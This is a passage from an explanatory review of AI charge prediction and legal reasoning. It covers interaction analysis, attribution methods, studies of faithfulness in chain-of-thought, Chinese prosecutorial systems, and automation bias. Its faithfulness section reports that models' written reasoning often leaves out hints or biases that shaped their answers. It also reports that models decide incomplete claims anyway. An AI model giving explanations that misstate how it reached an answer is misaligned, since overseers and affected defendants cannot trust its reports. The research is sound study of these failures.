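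A study from outside criminal law measures the problem more directly. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, using the state's training material for the officials who decide claims. They left one to four facts needed for the decision out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was that nobody could decide yet. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and guidance. On the incomplete cases, the systems were right only 15% of the time on average and otherwise decided the claim anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of these cases, although none of them contained a fact that disqualified the person.

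Detailed instructions to withhold judgement when facts are missing raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered it on complete cases from 85% to 68%. Its overall accuracy rose from 54% to 80%, mainly because most of the cases were incomplete. If only 5% had been, the instructions would have lowered overall accuracy from about 82% to 69%. Evaluators therefore have to report accuracy on the two kinds of case separately, just as they have to report wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately.

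Afane and colleagues reduced this drawback by splitting the work among three prompts. In the first, the model lists the conditions the law requires, without assessing them. In the second, it compares each condition with the facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. In the third, it reviews those marks and decides whether a missing fact could change the outcome. If one could, the model names the fact and does not decide the claim. The system was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases.

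A similar checklist could be made from the elements of a crime, and it would show a prosecutor what to investigate. It would probably work less well on criminal files. Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by removing facts, and they note that real files are messier, with conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. In the livestock case, the file had evidence for every item on the list, and the prosecutors had to decide whether the evidence of intent was strong enough.

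## Examining the inside of a model and the reasons it writes

Tests on altered or innocent cases compare a model's answers across many texts. Another approach is to investigate what produced a single correct answer. A researcher can hide parts of the text and record how the model's score changes, or build a model whose intermediate steps a lawyer can read. With a language model, anyone can also ask it to explain its answer.

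### Interaction analysis

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which its authors revised in May 2025, applies interaction analysis to language models that name a charge. The method measures how phrases in a case raise or lower the model's score for a charge, separately and together. It has five steps:

1. Score the answer. The model receives a short case and must name the defendant's crime in one word. If it gives the answer "Assault" a probability p, the score v is log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, and 90% gives about 2.2. If the answer has several tokens, their scores add up.
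2. Mask the phrases. Legal experts choose ten phrases from the case. A program hides them in every possible combination, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and records the score for each. To hide a phrase, it replaces the phrase's vectors with fixed baseline values and leaves the rest of the text alone.
3. Compute the effects. An AND effect belongs to a set of phrases and counts only when all of them are visible. An OR effect counts when at least one of them is visible.
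4. Label the phrases as relevant to the charge, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading ones, such as those that describe what somebody else did.
5. Calculate what share of the effects is reliable, meaning that it comes from phrases that should matter.

If v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible, the AND effect of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), with the sum running over every subset T of S.

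Suppose the two phrases are "took the phone" and "from the owner's pocket", and the charge is theft. The score is 0 when both are hidden, 1 when only the first is visible, 0.5 when only the second is visible, and 2.5 when both are. The phrases have effects of 1 and 0.5 on their own. If they worked separately, the score for both would be 1.5, but it is 2.5, so their joint effect is

2.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.0.

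OR effects describe redundant clues. For example, "stabbed" and "with a knife" might each raise the score for injury, but the second adds little once the first is visible. The program splits every score into an AND part and an OR part, and chooses the split that minimizes the total size of all the effects.

An AND effect is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The program divides an OR effect equally among its phrases and counts only the relevant phrases' share as reliable. The ratio of reliable effects is then

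total size of the reliable effects / total size of all the effects,

where size ignores plus and minus signs, and both totals leave out effects below a small threshold.

### Correct answers that depend on the wrong facts

The team analysed four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek model of the same size are general models, while SaulLM-7B was built for English legal text and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. For each task, the team took 100 cases from three Chinese collections, including CAIL2018, and two English ones. Two lawyers with more than ten years of experience chose the phrases, and sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled them by majority vote.

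More than half of the effects were unreliable, in both the legal and the general models. Most of the strength came from single phrases or small sets of phrases. The effects also largely cancelled each other. If one phrase adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 0.6, only 0.4 remains out of a total size of 1.6, so 75% has cancelled. By this measure, more than 60% cancelled in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 30% cancelled in the other, SaulLM on the European human rights cases.

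In one case, Andy and Bob quarrelled with Charlie. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. When asked about Andy, SaulLM answered "Assault", which the team counts as correct. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for that answer by 0.47 and 0.33, as they should. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "injuring" by 0.19, while "death" lowered it by 1.04, although all three describe what Bob did. Only 41.5% of the effects were reliable. BAI-Law also named the right charge for Andy, and 44.5% of its effects were reliable.

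The ratio ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether effects cancel out. The three effects of Bob's acts add up to only 0.08, so together they hardly changed the score in this case. They matter more in other cases. If Bob had used the shovel without killing anyone, "death" would no longer offset "with a shovel", and Andy's score for assault would probably have been much higher because of what Bob did.

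In another case, two men robbed a judge at knifepoint while the judge was on the way home from work. When asked what crime the men had committed, SaulLM answered "Robbery". It gave the same answer when the team made the victim a lawyer or a policeman. When the victim was a programmer or a volunteer, it answered "Not mentioned". The victim's occupation does not affect whether this was a robbery, so the changed answer is an error.

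The ratio of reliable effects was between 81% and 85% for every occupation the team tried, among the highest in the study, so anyone who relied on it would have picked this as one of the model's better answers. Swapping a single word revealed the problem without any masking.

### How much the ratio shows

The team proves that the effects add up exactly to the model's score on each of the 1,024 versions of a case, and treats this as partial evidence that the effects are the patterns the model uses. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the formula has an effect for every set of phrases and can therefore reproduce any 1,024 numbers, whatever process produced them.

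A more informative finding is that only a few effects are large. In a case about a fist fight, SaulLM's 50 largest effects had an average size of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. But the sizes of the small effects still add up to about 10, compared with 3.9 for the large ones. The small effects may be mostly noise that cancels out, or they may be a diffuse part of how the model reaches its answer. A ratio based on the large effects cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

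The same scores can also produce different ratios. In the two-phrase example, effects of 1 and 0.5 with a joint effect of 1 reproduce all four scores. So does a description in which the first phrase adds 0.5, the second adds nothing, having at least one of them adds 0.5, and having both adds another 1.5. The effect sizes total 2.5 in each description, so choosing the smallest total cannot decide between them. If the first phrase is relevant and the second irrelevant, the ratio is 80% under one description and 90% under the other. The ratio may vary less in real cases, but a gap of three points, as between SaulLM and BAI-Law on Andy's case, probably means little.

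Other weaknesses come from the inputs. Real cases do not contain baseline values in place of phrases like "with a shovel", so the model's scores on masked text may partly reflect how strange the text is. The analysis also cannot detect reliance on a phrase that the lawyers did not choose, because the rest of the text stays visible. Each added phrase doubles the number of versions to test, so 20 phrases would require more than a million. The team also shortened the cases to their most informative words. It then inserted words that should not matter, such as emotions and occupations, to look for particular flaws. The results show how the models react to such words, but not how often real fact descriptions contain them.

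The labelling rules are strict. In the fist fight case, annotators marked "anger" and "dissatisfaction" as irrelevant because they are not the direct reason for the charge. But a judge has to infer intent from circumstances and might reasonably treat anger as a sign that a punch was deliberate. Similarly, if Andy and Bob attacked Charlie together, Chinese law could hold Andy responsible for the death too, and Bob's acts would no longer be forbidden as grounds for judging Andy. The annotators also disagreed, with three of the 16 considering "had an argument" relevant and three considering Bob's "hit" relevant.

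The team also treats cancelling effects as a sign of noise, but a lawyer would want some effects to cancel. In a robbery case, for example, "took the phone" should raise the score for theft and "threatened the owner" should lower it.

The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They also had to answer in one word, so the finding that they rely on only a few phrases at a time does not show what a model can do when it reasons at length first. Outsiders would find it difficult to repeat the analysis on the strongest commercial models, because masking requires access to the vectors inside the model.

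The team presents its work as a warning rather than a benchmark, and considers the patterns in current models too poor for a meaningful comparison between them. That description fits the evidence. On simple cases that the models judged correctly, phrases that should not matter had large effects on the score, but the exact percentages depend a lot on the method.

### Highlighted passages and attribution scores

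A cheaper way to explain one answer is to give each word or passage a score for its contribution, which a program can show to the user as highlighting. Integrated gradients is a common method of this kind. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline b to the real text x and accumulates the effect of each part on the model's output F:

a_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂x_i dt.

These scores don't show how the inputs combine. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each represent a legal condition, with a value of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. A rule that requires both conditions, F = x₁x₂, gives each input a score of 0.5, and so does a rule that adds them, F = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. A judge applying the four-element theory follows a rule like the first and a classifier may follow one like the second, but the highlighting would be the same. Interaction analysis distinguishes the two rules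 because the joint effect is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) compared attribution scores with courts' own reasons. They trained a BERT model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles the applicant claimed had been violated and which the court found had been violated. They then scored each paragraph of the facts with integrated gradients and with a method for finding what separates one outcome from another. They compared these scores with the paragraphs that the judges had referred to in the ruling. A program could identify those paragraphs in 2,770 of the 11,000 cases.

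The correlations between the scores and the judges' references ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model was also poor at recognising claims the court had rejected, with an F1 of 17.0, compared with 78.4 for claims it had upheld. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The low correlations have other possible explanations. The attribution methods may describe the model badly, so the model could depend on the right paragraphs without the scores showing it. A program's list of the paragraphs that judges mention is also an imperfect record of what persuaded them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite research in which legal experts disagreed about which facts explained an outcome. But if experts disagree that much, highlighted passages are also hard to check, and a lawyer may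 accept one simply because it looks sensible.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also altered the model's internal vectors so that a linear classifier could no longer detect a given legal concept in them. The F1 score fell by at most 0.26 points and sometimes rose. This suggests that the model did not need the concepts, though it might have used them in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

The fact that a concept is easy to detect in a model is also little evidence that the model uses it, as with the probes on Chinese cases. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, found that simple classifiers could identify all 26 standard factors of American trade-secret law almost perfectly from the activations of three small models. But a classifier that counted words and word pairs did nearly as well on the same short, artificial passages. In one model, a single internal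 feature was the best signal for both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it", which are separate legal factors. Zhang and Ashley leave for later work whether the models' outputs depend on these features.

Other researchers train a model to pick out sentences as the rationale for its prediction. *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?* (Medvedeva, 2025) criticises a well-known dataset for this task, built from Indian judgments, because it contains facts that were available only after the decision. The sentences the model picks out may therefore just reveal the outcome.

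### Models that answer element questions first

Researchers can make a classifier answer questions that a lawyer would ask and then compute the charge from the answers, instead of explaining its prediction afterwards. QAjudge, a 2020 system that Cui and colleagues include in their survey, works this way. In the case of the man on the bus, the questions might include whether anyone used violence and whether the defendant intended to keep the phone. A lawyer can read the answers and see whether the system got intent wrong.

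An and colleagues accept that models of this kind are easier to interpret than those that return only a charge, but warn that the models' reasoning may still violate the four-element theory, as it would if the last step simply added up the answers. The questions may also be incomplete. An and colleagues describe an earlier method whose questions cover harm to life but not loss of money, so it cannot extract the elements of every charge.

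A related design in machine learning is the concept bottleneck model, which has a layer where each component stands for a named concept and computes its answer from that layer alone. The answer can still depend on more than the named concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a component can predict a concept and still carry other information. Suppose the component for violence has the value 0.9 when the text mentions a knife and 0.8 when the robber used fists. Both values mean "violence", but the next layer can use the difference to detect the knife, so the charge can depend on the weapon even though the list of concepts doesn't include it.

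Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, note that concept models often lose accuracy. During training, they penalize the amount of information the concept layer keeps about the input, while preserving what it needs for the answer. This improved all six kinds of concept model they tested, on three benchmarks. Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar penalty for each component. Neither study concerns charges, so it is unknown how well this would work on a list of criminal elements.

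A simpler safeguard is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Ten such answers have 1,024 combinations, which leaves much less room for hidden information than ten decimal numbers do. This stricter design still moves part of the problem to the step that answers the questions. If the system answers "yes" to violence whenever the text mentions a knife, the charge will be wrong for a knife in a shopping bag, even if the final step follows the law perfectly. Each question therefore needs the same substitution tests as a charge classifier, with the advantage that a failed test points to one element.

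### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write reasons in ordinary legal prose, and they usually write them well. *CLaw* (2025) tested ten models on 254 Chinese cases. The models generally scored high for structure and clarity, but finding the right statute was a separate difficulty. In *Vichara* (2026), a study of Indian appeals, three practising advocates rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked to the case. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), law students and other models graded the reasoning on 30 European human rights cases separately from the decision. These studies measure how good the reasons are, but even excellent reasons may have had no part in producing the answer.

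In some methods, the written reasons play no part in choosing the charge. *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases* (2018) trains a program to write the reasons section of a Chinese criminal judgment. Given the fact description x and the charge v, the program searches for the text y that maximises P(y | x, v). The charge is decided before the program writes the reasons, so those reasons cannot show what led to it. If the charge were wrong, the program would still search for the most probable reasons for that charge.

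An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would tend to change the answer.
- The answer depends on the written steps and not on some other factor.
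- The steps include every factor that was important.
- The steps are sound by the standards of the field, such as the law.

They apply the last condition less strictly because a model can accurately report its own faulty reasoning. In the phone case, a model might write that the man meant to keep the phone, then conclude "theft". If it still concludes "theft" after someone changes that step to "he mistook the phone for his own", its conclusion did not depend on the sentence about intent.

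Much of the evidence on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer comes from tests that use hints. Researchers add a supposed answer to a question, keep the cases in which the model follows it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hint about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can make written reasoning look less faithful than it is, and suggest that it may be more faithful on hard tasks, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer. If so, a model's written reasons may reveal less about how it decided an obvious theft than a borderline one.

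Researchers often rely on models' written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the subject, and in 21.7% of them the main claims depended on a model's reasoning reflecting what it computed. This was true of three of the 13 papers on law and finance, a sample too small to compare with other fields.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested the same question on legal tasks. They instructed seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. They then swapped the authority while keeping the facts the same. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, and the model must decide whether this violates the right to private life. After the swap, it must decide whether the same conduct violates the ban on torture. A model that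 applies the authority should usually change its verdict.

The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Swapping that authority for another changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of European Court of Human Rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43% to 50% of cases about confidentiality agreements. Rewording the question while keeping the law the same changed 14% to 23% of the European verdicts, so some of the changes after a swap are probably noise.

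An unchanged verdict is sometimes correct, because the same facts can violate two articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the verdict should change. For the confidentiality agreements, the models changed their verdict in 50% to 67% of these. Each model had only 12 such cases, but one that applied the clause it named should have come close to 100%.

In another task, the models had to choose the correct holding of an American court. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", at most 22% of the answers changed. This is the least worrying of their results, because the rest of the excerpt may contain enough to identify the holding. Most settings in the study had 30 cases, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. Still, a correct citation in a model's reasons is weak evidence that the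 verdict depended on it, at least for open models of this size. A similar test for charges would be to ask a model whether a set of facts establishes theft under Article 264, and then whether the same facts establish robbery under Article 263.

A model's written reasons can also omit a factor that influenced its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that an explanation presents as important with those that change the answer when another model edits them. On a task about social bias, some explanations left out the influence of bias. If SaulLM had explained in writing why the robbery of a programmer was "not mentioned", it might well have omitted the occupation.

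Some evidence is more positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted how another model would behave, with and without its explanation. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text so that their own decision would change, and the larger models did this more reliably. That partly answers *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), in which models could easily propose changes that altered their answer but struggled to find small ones. A lawyer who wants to know what would turn a robbery into a seizure needs the small change. In *An Empirical Study*, giving the model a rationale to work from also made its edits look more like a human's but less faithful.

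A model's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple way to score such reasons. Someone changes a detail of the input, such as the victim's occupation, and records whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the detail. The correlation between the two over many cases is the measure of faithfulness.

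| | Reasons mention the occupation | Reasons do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge changed (20 cases) | 5 | 15 |
| Charge did not change (80 cases) | 10 | 70 |

The correlation is (5 × 70 − 15 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 15 × 85), or about 0.14, so the reasons are a very weak guide to when the occupation mattered. The 15 cases in the top right are the worst, because an irrelevant fact changed the charge and a reader of the reasons would not find out. A model cannot get a good score by mentioning every detail, because the correlation is high only if the model mentions a detail more often when it matters.

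### How a judge's reasons differ

A judge's written reasons may not be faithful either. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and asked it for a one-paragraph rationale. The model's paragraphs seemed about as clear and sophisticated as the judges'. In three instances, a judge's decision did not match the reasons the judge gave.

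But a defendant can still appeal against the stated reasons. If a court writes that the man on the bus meant to keep the phone, and the defence shows that he owned an identical one, a higher court can overturn the conviction without knowing what actually influenced the first judge.

If someone shows that a model's stated reason about intent is wrong, the model may return "theft" again with a new reason, because the old one may never have influenced the answer. The correction also won't affect later cases unless a developer retrains the model, whereas a judge can learn from being overturned. The model's reasons can be appealed only once a judge adopts them as their own in a judgment.

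An and colleagues note that many legal experts want a right to explanation for automated decisions, especially for the party that loses. The European Union's data protection law already refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A written explanation that had no influence on the output does not provide that information, even if its legal reasoning is sound. Substitution tests would come closer, because they show which facts would have changed the predicted charge.

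## Deciding whether judges, prosecutors or lawyers should use a model

Whether someone should use a charge prediction model depends partly on their role. Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers work from different documents, and their mistakes hurt different people. Medvedeva and McBride criticise papers that recommend a system to "legal professionals" in general, because a test on one user's documents is weak evidence of how the system would perform on another's.

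### Three users and their documents

A judge who is checking a draft judgment has the whole file, has heard the parties and has already written the facts. A model that receives those facts will usually predict the charge in the draft, because the judge selected facts that support it. If the judge left out a defendant's claim that he mistook someone else's phone for his own, the model will also predict theft, and this false reassurance hurts the defendant. If the model wrongly predicts a different charge, the judge loses time and may change a correct draft to the wrong charge. A judge must also give reasons, which a bare label does not provide. Medvedeva and McBride think judges should not use such a model at all, even to check whether a planned decision matches the prediction.

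A Chinese prosecutor works from the police file, which includes statements that may conflict and the police's opinion on the offence. A wrong label can put an innocent person on trial, or let a robber face only a charge of seizure. Courts might not correct the mistake. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that 87% of Chinese criminal cases now involve a plea. In those cases, Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law directs the court to generally follow the prosecutor's charge.

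A prosecutor also has to choose a charge that the evidence can prove. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, a 2026 essay co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a New Mexico case in which someone in a car fired near a sheriff's deputy. The deputy's camera recorded the shots but not the shooter, and no shot hit the deputy's car. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but the state's courts do not presume that someone who fires a gun intends to kill. The prosecutor chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and did not require proof of that intent. A model that predicted attempted murder might have matched the events well and still been a poor guide to what to charge.

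A defence lawyer begins with the client's account and, under China's Criminal Procedure Law, can also read the case file once prosecutors start examining the case. An overly gloomy forecast may lead the client to accept a plea offer worse than the likely result in court, and an overly hopeful one may lead the client to refuse a good offer. Medvedeva and McBride consider a legal explanation of the prediction desirable but not essential for lawyers, who should explain the likely outcomes themselves. They consider it essential for people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of the prediction.

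### The Shanghai "AI prosecutor"

In December 2021, newspapers reported that a machine in Shanghai could charge people with crimes with more than 97% accuracy. According to The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'* (2021), the Pudong district procuratorate built and tested it with a team led by Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The tool extracted 1,000 features from a written case description and returned one of eight charges, including theft, fraud, dangerous driving and intentional injury. The team trained it on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020.

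The 97% probably measures how often the tool's charge matched the recorded one. The press reports do not describe the test cases. If all of them involved one of the eight offences, the tool was not tested on cases that involved only other offences or warranted no charge. Most of the eight charges should also be easy to tell apart, since descriptions of drunk driving and theft, for example, share few words. If prosecutors wrote the descriptions after choosing the charge, the wording may have revealed that choice.

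Science and Technology Daily (2022) repeated the figure as the tool's accuracy in judging "whether a person is guilty". Only a test that included innocent people could support this much stronger claim, and nothing in the earlier report suggests there was one.

The Korea Times also quotes an anonymous prosecutor in Guangzhou, who said that 97% might be high for a technology but asked who would take responsibility for the mistakes. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's draft work report for 2026, Chinese prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025. A 3% error rate would affect about 42,000 of them, although the tool covered only eight offences and prosecutors would presumably catch some of its errors.

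The Decoder, a technology news site, described the tool as still in development and testing. There appears to be no public record that prosecutors adopted it, and Shanghai's prosecutors have since ordered something different.

### Systems in use by late 2026

Shanghai Government Procurement's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求* is a tender for upgrading the Shanghai prosecutors' language model system. It covers 12 kinds of offence, five of which were also on the Pudong list. The contractor must process more than 20 million pages of case files. The system is to flag contradictions between statements, draft interrogation questions, review evidence, write documents and help with sentencing. Each summary of evidence must link to the passage it came from, and prosecutors can edit the text before they confirm it.

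None of the first 208 functions in the tender chooses a charge, but a suggested charge could still reach the prosecutor indirectly. The system is to extract the facts and law articles that the police put forward, replace phrases such as "our bureau" with wording that suits the prosecutors, and draft a report that ends with an opinion. A prosecutor who works from that draft begins with the police's view of the case. The tender also requires at least 90% of the system's answers to be correct, but its table of targets does not define a correct answer.

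The best-known Chinese system is called 206. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, a survey current to August 2025, says that the Shanghai High People's Court developed it with the company iFlytek. It checks whether a case file contains each required piece of evidence, and suggests laws and sentences. Wu and Lin write that prosecutors may show a suspect the system's predicted sentence while discussing a plea.

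In Jiangsu, a platform compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the difference exceeds a threshold. This is close to what Medvedeva and McBride oppose, though it concerns the sentence rather than the charge. A tender for the second phase of Shanghai's "Digital Court" instead calls for a system that extracts the key elements of a case and lets judges edit them and inspect the extraction rules. A judge can correct a wrong element directly, whereas a warning about a sentence leaves the judge to guess what caused it.

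Defence lawyers have a program called Fa Xiaotao, which finds similar cases and calculates how often each side won. According to Wu and Lin, the lawyers have no access to 206 and often do not know that prosecutors are using it.

### The efficiency case

Developers and courts defend these tools mainly by saying that they save time. The Hainan High People's Court reports that its drafting system cut the time needed to produce judgments by more than half, and the time for procedural documents by up to 90%. Stephen Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, cites a report that AI had reduced judges' workload by more than a third. Using data from Shanghai's procuratorate, Wu and Lin found that cases handled with AI assistance took 23% less time.

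Delay harms defendants too, particularly those in custody, so savings of this size matter. But the Hainan figures concern drafting, and a court can automate much of its drafting without asking a model which crime the defendant committed. The figures also measure only speed. Finding out whether the judgments were as good would require other comparisons, such as how often higher courts overturned them.

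*人工智能辅助定罪的进展、理论与应用*, a Chinese article on AI-assisted conviction, argues that large numbers of past judgments contain the working logic of conviction, and that plea cases are a particularly good opportunity for AI to help confirm guilt. Predictions will most often match the result in plea cases, since nobody disputes the charge. But a false confession would also be hardest to detect in these cases, because the written facts will support the charge, and a model that confirms guilt from those facts adds almost no protection against a wrongful conviction.

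### How people use a machine's suggestion

Having a person make the final decision, which developers often offer as a reply to such worries, helps only if that person would notice and reject a bad suggestion. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes this less likely. So does anchoring, in which the first number or answer a person receives pulls later judgments towards it.

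Wu and Lin report from their fieldwork that Shanghai prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the system's recommended sentence once it was on the screen. They also found that judges accepted 75.8% of sentencing recommendations made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of the others. The higher rate may reflect better recommendations, but judges can also use 206, so the two sides may agree because they received the same suggestion. Prosecutors may also have used AI more in simple cases. The data do not separate these explanations.

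Algorithms have also influenced officials' decisions in other settings. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that American judges changed their sentencing in response to an algorithm's risk scores. In Toronto, officials relied on a tool that predicted when a beach was safe for swimming. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) reports that the water was unsafe on most of the days when the tool predicted it was safe, and that the officials responsible for oversight never questioned the tool.

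Deferring to a model does more harm if its suggestions lean one way. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos from 20 real American police reports about shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspect's name and race, told the model to act for the prosecution or the defence, and made a second version of each report with an obvious legal flaw, such as unconstitutional police conduct. The model consistently favoured prosecution, even when it was acting for the defence or the report contained the flaw. GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old by late 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly current models lean. The design is still worth copying, because a test without flawed reports would not have revealed the problem.

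None of these studies measures how a suggested charge changes a prosecutor's choice. An experiment could give the same files to two randomly chosen groups of prosecutors, one of which records a charge before seeing the model's. The files should include enough cases that the model gets wrong to measure how often prosecutors follow its wrong suggestions. Wu and Lin recommend that judges also form an initial opinion before consulting the system.

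### Unequal treatment

Pulvino and colleagues expected their model to treat Black and white suspects differently but found no stark difference. They warn that newer models may pick up subtler cues, such as a name that suggests race, so the result may not hold for those models.

In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues gave four newer models an invented Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share the children's time. On average, GPT-5 nano gave a father who had been violent to the mother 1.9% of the time, and a mother who had been violent to the father 22.2%. The gap reversed when the team replaced the parents' names with "Parent1" and "Parent2". The parent in the father's position then got 14.7% and the one in the mother's position 5.3%.

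The gap between the named parents is about two and a half standard errors, with 18 usable answers for each. The team tried nine circumstances on each model, which makes a chance result more likely. Harašta and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and custody decisions are very different from criminal charges. Their method would still work for charges, since a buyer can change a suspect's name or sex and rerun the file.

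In the earlier example on occupation, SaulLM named robbery when the victim was a judge but not when the victim was a programmer. For region, the best evidence comes from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that predicts reoffending and that American courts use in bail decisions. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was ten times lower than in the training data, so the tool's predictions failed badly there. A charge model trained on national data could have similar trouble where local rules or common offences differ.

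The experiment in *Judge AI* gives some support for using a model. In a simulated appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, while sympathy influenced the 31 American federal judges. A model may therefore treat people more equally than a judge in some respects. But the experiment covered a single appeal with agreed facts and a clear precedent, and *Judge AI* leaves open whether ignoring sympathy makes a better judge.

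### Legal rules

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk when it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. This covers a tool that suggests a charge to a judge, but not purely administrative help such as removing names from judgments.

The annex also covers systems that law enforcement authorities, including prosecutors, use to assess the reliability of evidence. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that only suggests a charge to a prosecutor, and this may depend on whether the country treats prosecutors as judicial authorities. The annex does not list a defence lawyer's private forecasting tool.

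Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, document them, test their accuracy and design them so that the people overseeing them can recognise over-reliance and override the output. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should check the date in the current text.

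In China, the main text is the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion on the use of AI in the judiciary. It gives AI a supporting role and says that AI must not replace the judge in deciding any case, however far the technology advances. Responsibility for a decision stays with the person who makes it, and users may decline to use judicial AI. The opinion also says that systems should be open to examination, interpretable and testable.

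The opinion is a policy guideline rather than an enforceable regulation, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. It does not specify whether a court must tell the parties that it used AI, so a defendant may have no reason to ask for the tests the opinion calls for. On 9 March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must keep an "assistive" role and should be developed prudently, according to Caixin Global (2026).

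Since September 2025, the Xiamen Maritime Court in China has required litigants who use AI on matters that could affect the result to identify the AI-generated parts, the tool and the prompts. The rule applies on a trial basis in this one court, which hears maritime cases. A similar rule for prosecutors would address Wu and Lin's complaint that the defence often does not know about 206.

### The argument against predictive tools

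Kapoor and colleagues argue that judgment prediction systems should not make final decisions, or even final recommendations to a decision-maker. One reason they give is that a judge usually has far more information than the model, including transcripts and evidence that can run to thousands of pages, and can question people. They also argue that responsibility becomes so diffuse that nobody is accountable. Vendors sell a tool as a replacement for staff, then cite the fine print about human oversight when it fails.

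They add evidence from tools that predict people's future behaviour. COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, was right about 65% of the time, no better than people with no background in criminal justice. This evidence applies poorly to charge prediction, because reoffending depends on future events, while a charge depends on what the person has already done. The point about missing information applies better. It is less serious for prosecutors if a language model processes the whole file, because they also decide mainly on the file, but it remains a strong objection for judges, who hear the witnesses.

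Kapoor and colleagues accept narrower tools. The US Social Security Administration uses one that flags a draft decision when it denies benefits without addressing a medical claim the applicant made. This mistake would almost certainly send the case back on appeal, and the tool can find it using only the claim and the draft. A criminal court could use a similar tool to flag a draft that convicts a defendant of theft without any finding on intent.

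Medvedeva and McBride give developers a checklist instead of a general prohibition:

- **User:** establish who will use the system.
- **Application:** define its purpose and the stage of the legal process at which people will use it.
- **Data:** check that the test set mirrors the data the user has at that stage.
- **Explanation:** decide whether the use requires explanations and, if so, of what kind.
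- **Ethics:** identify the benefits and harms of its predictions, including wrong ones, and the wider effects of the design on individuals, the law and society.

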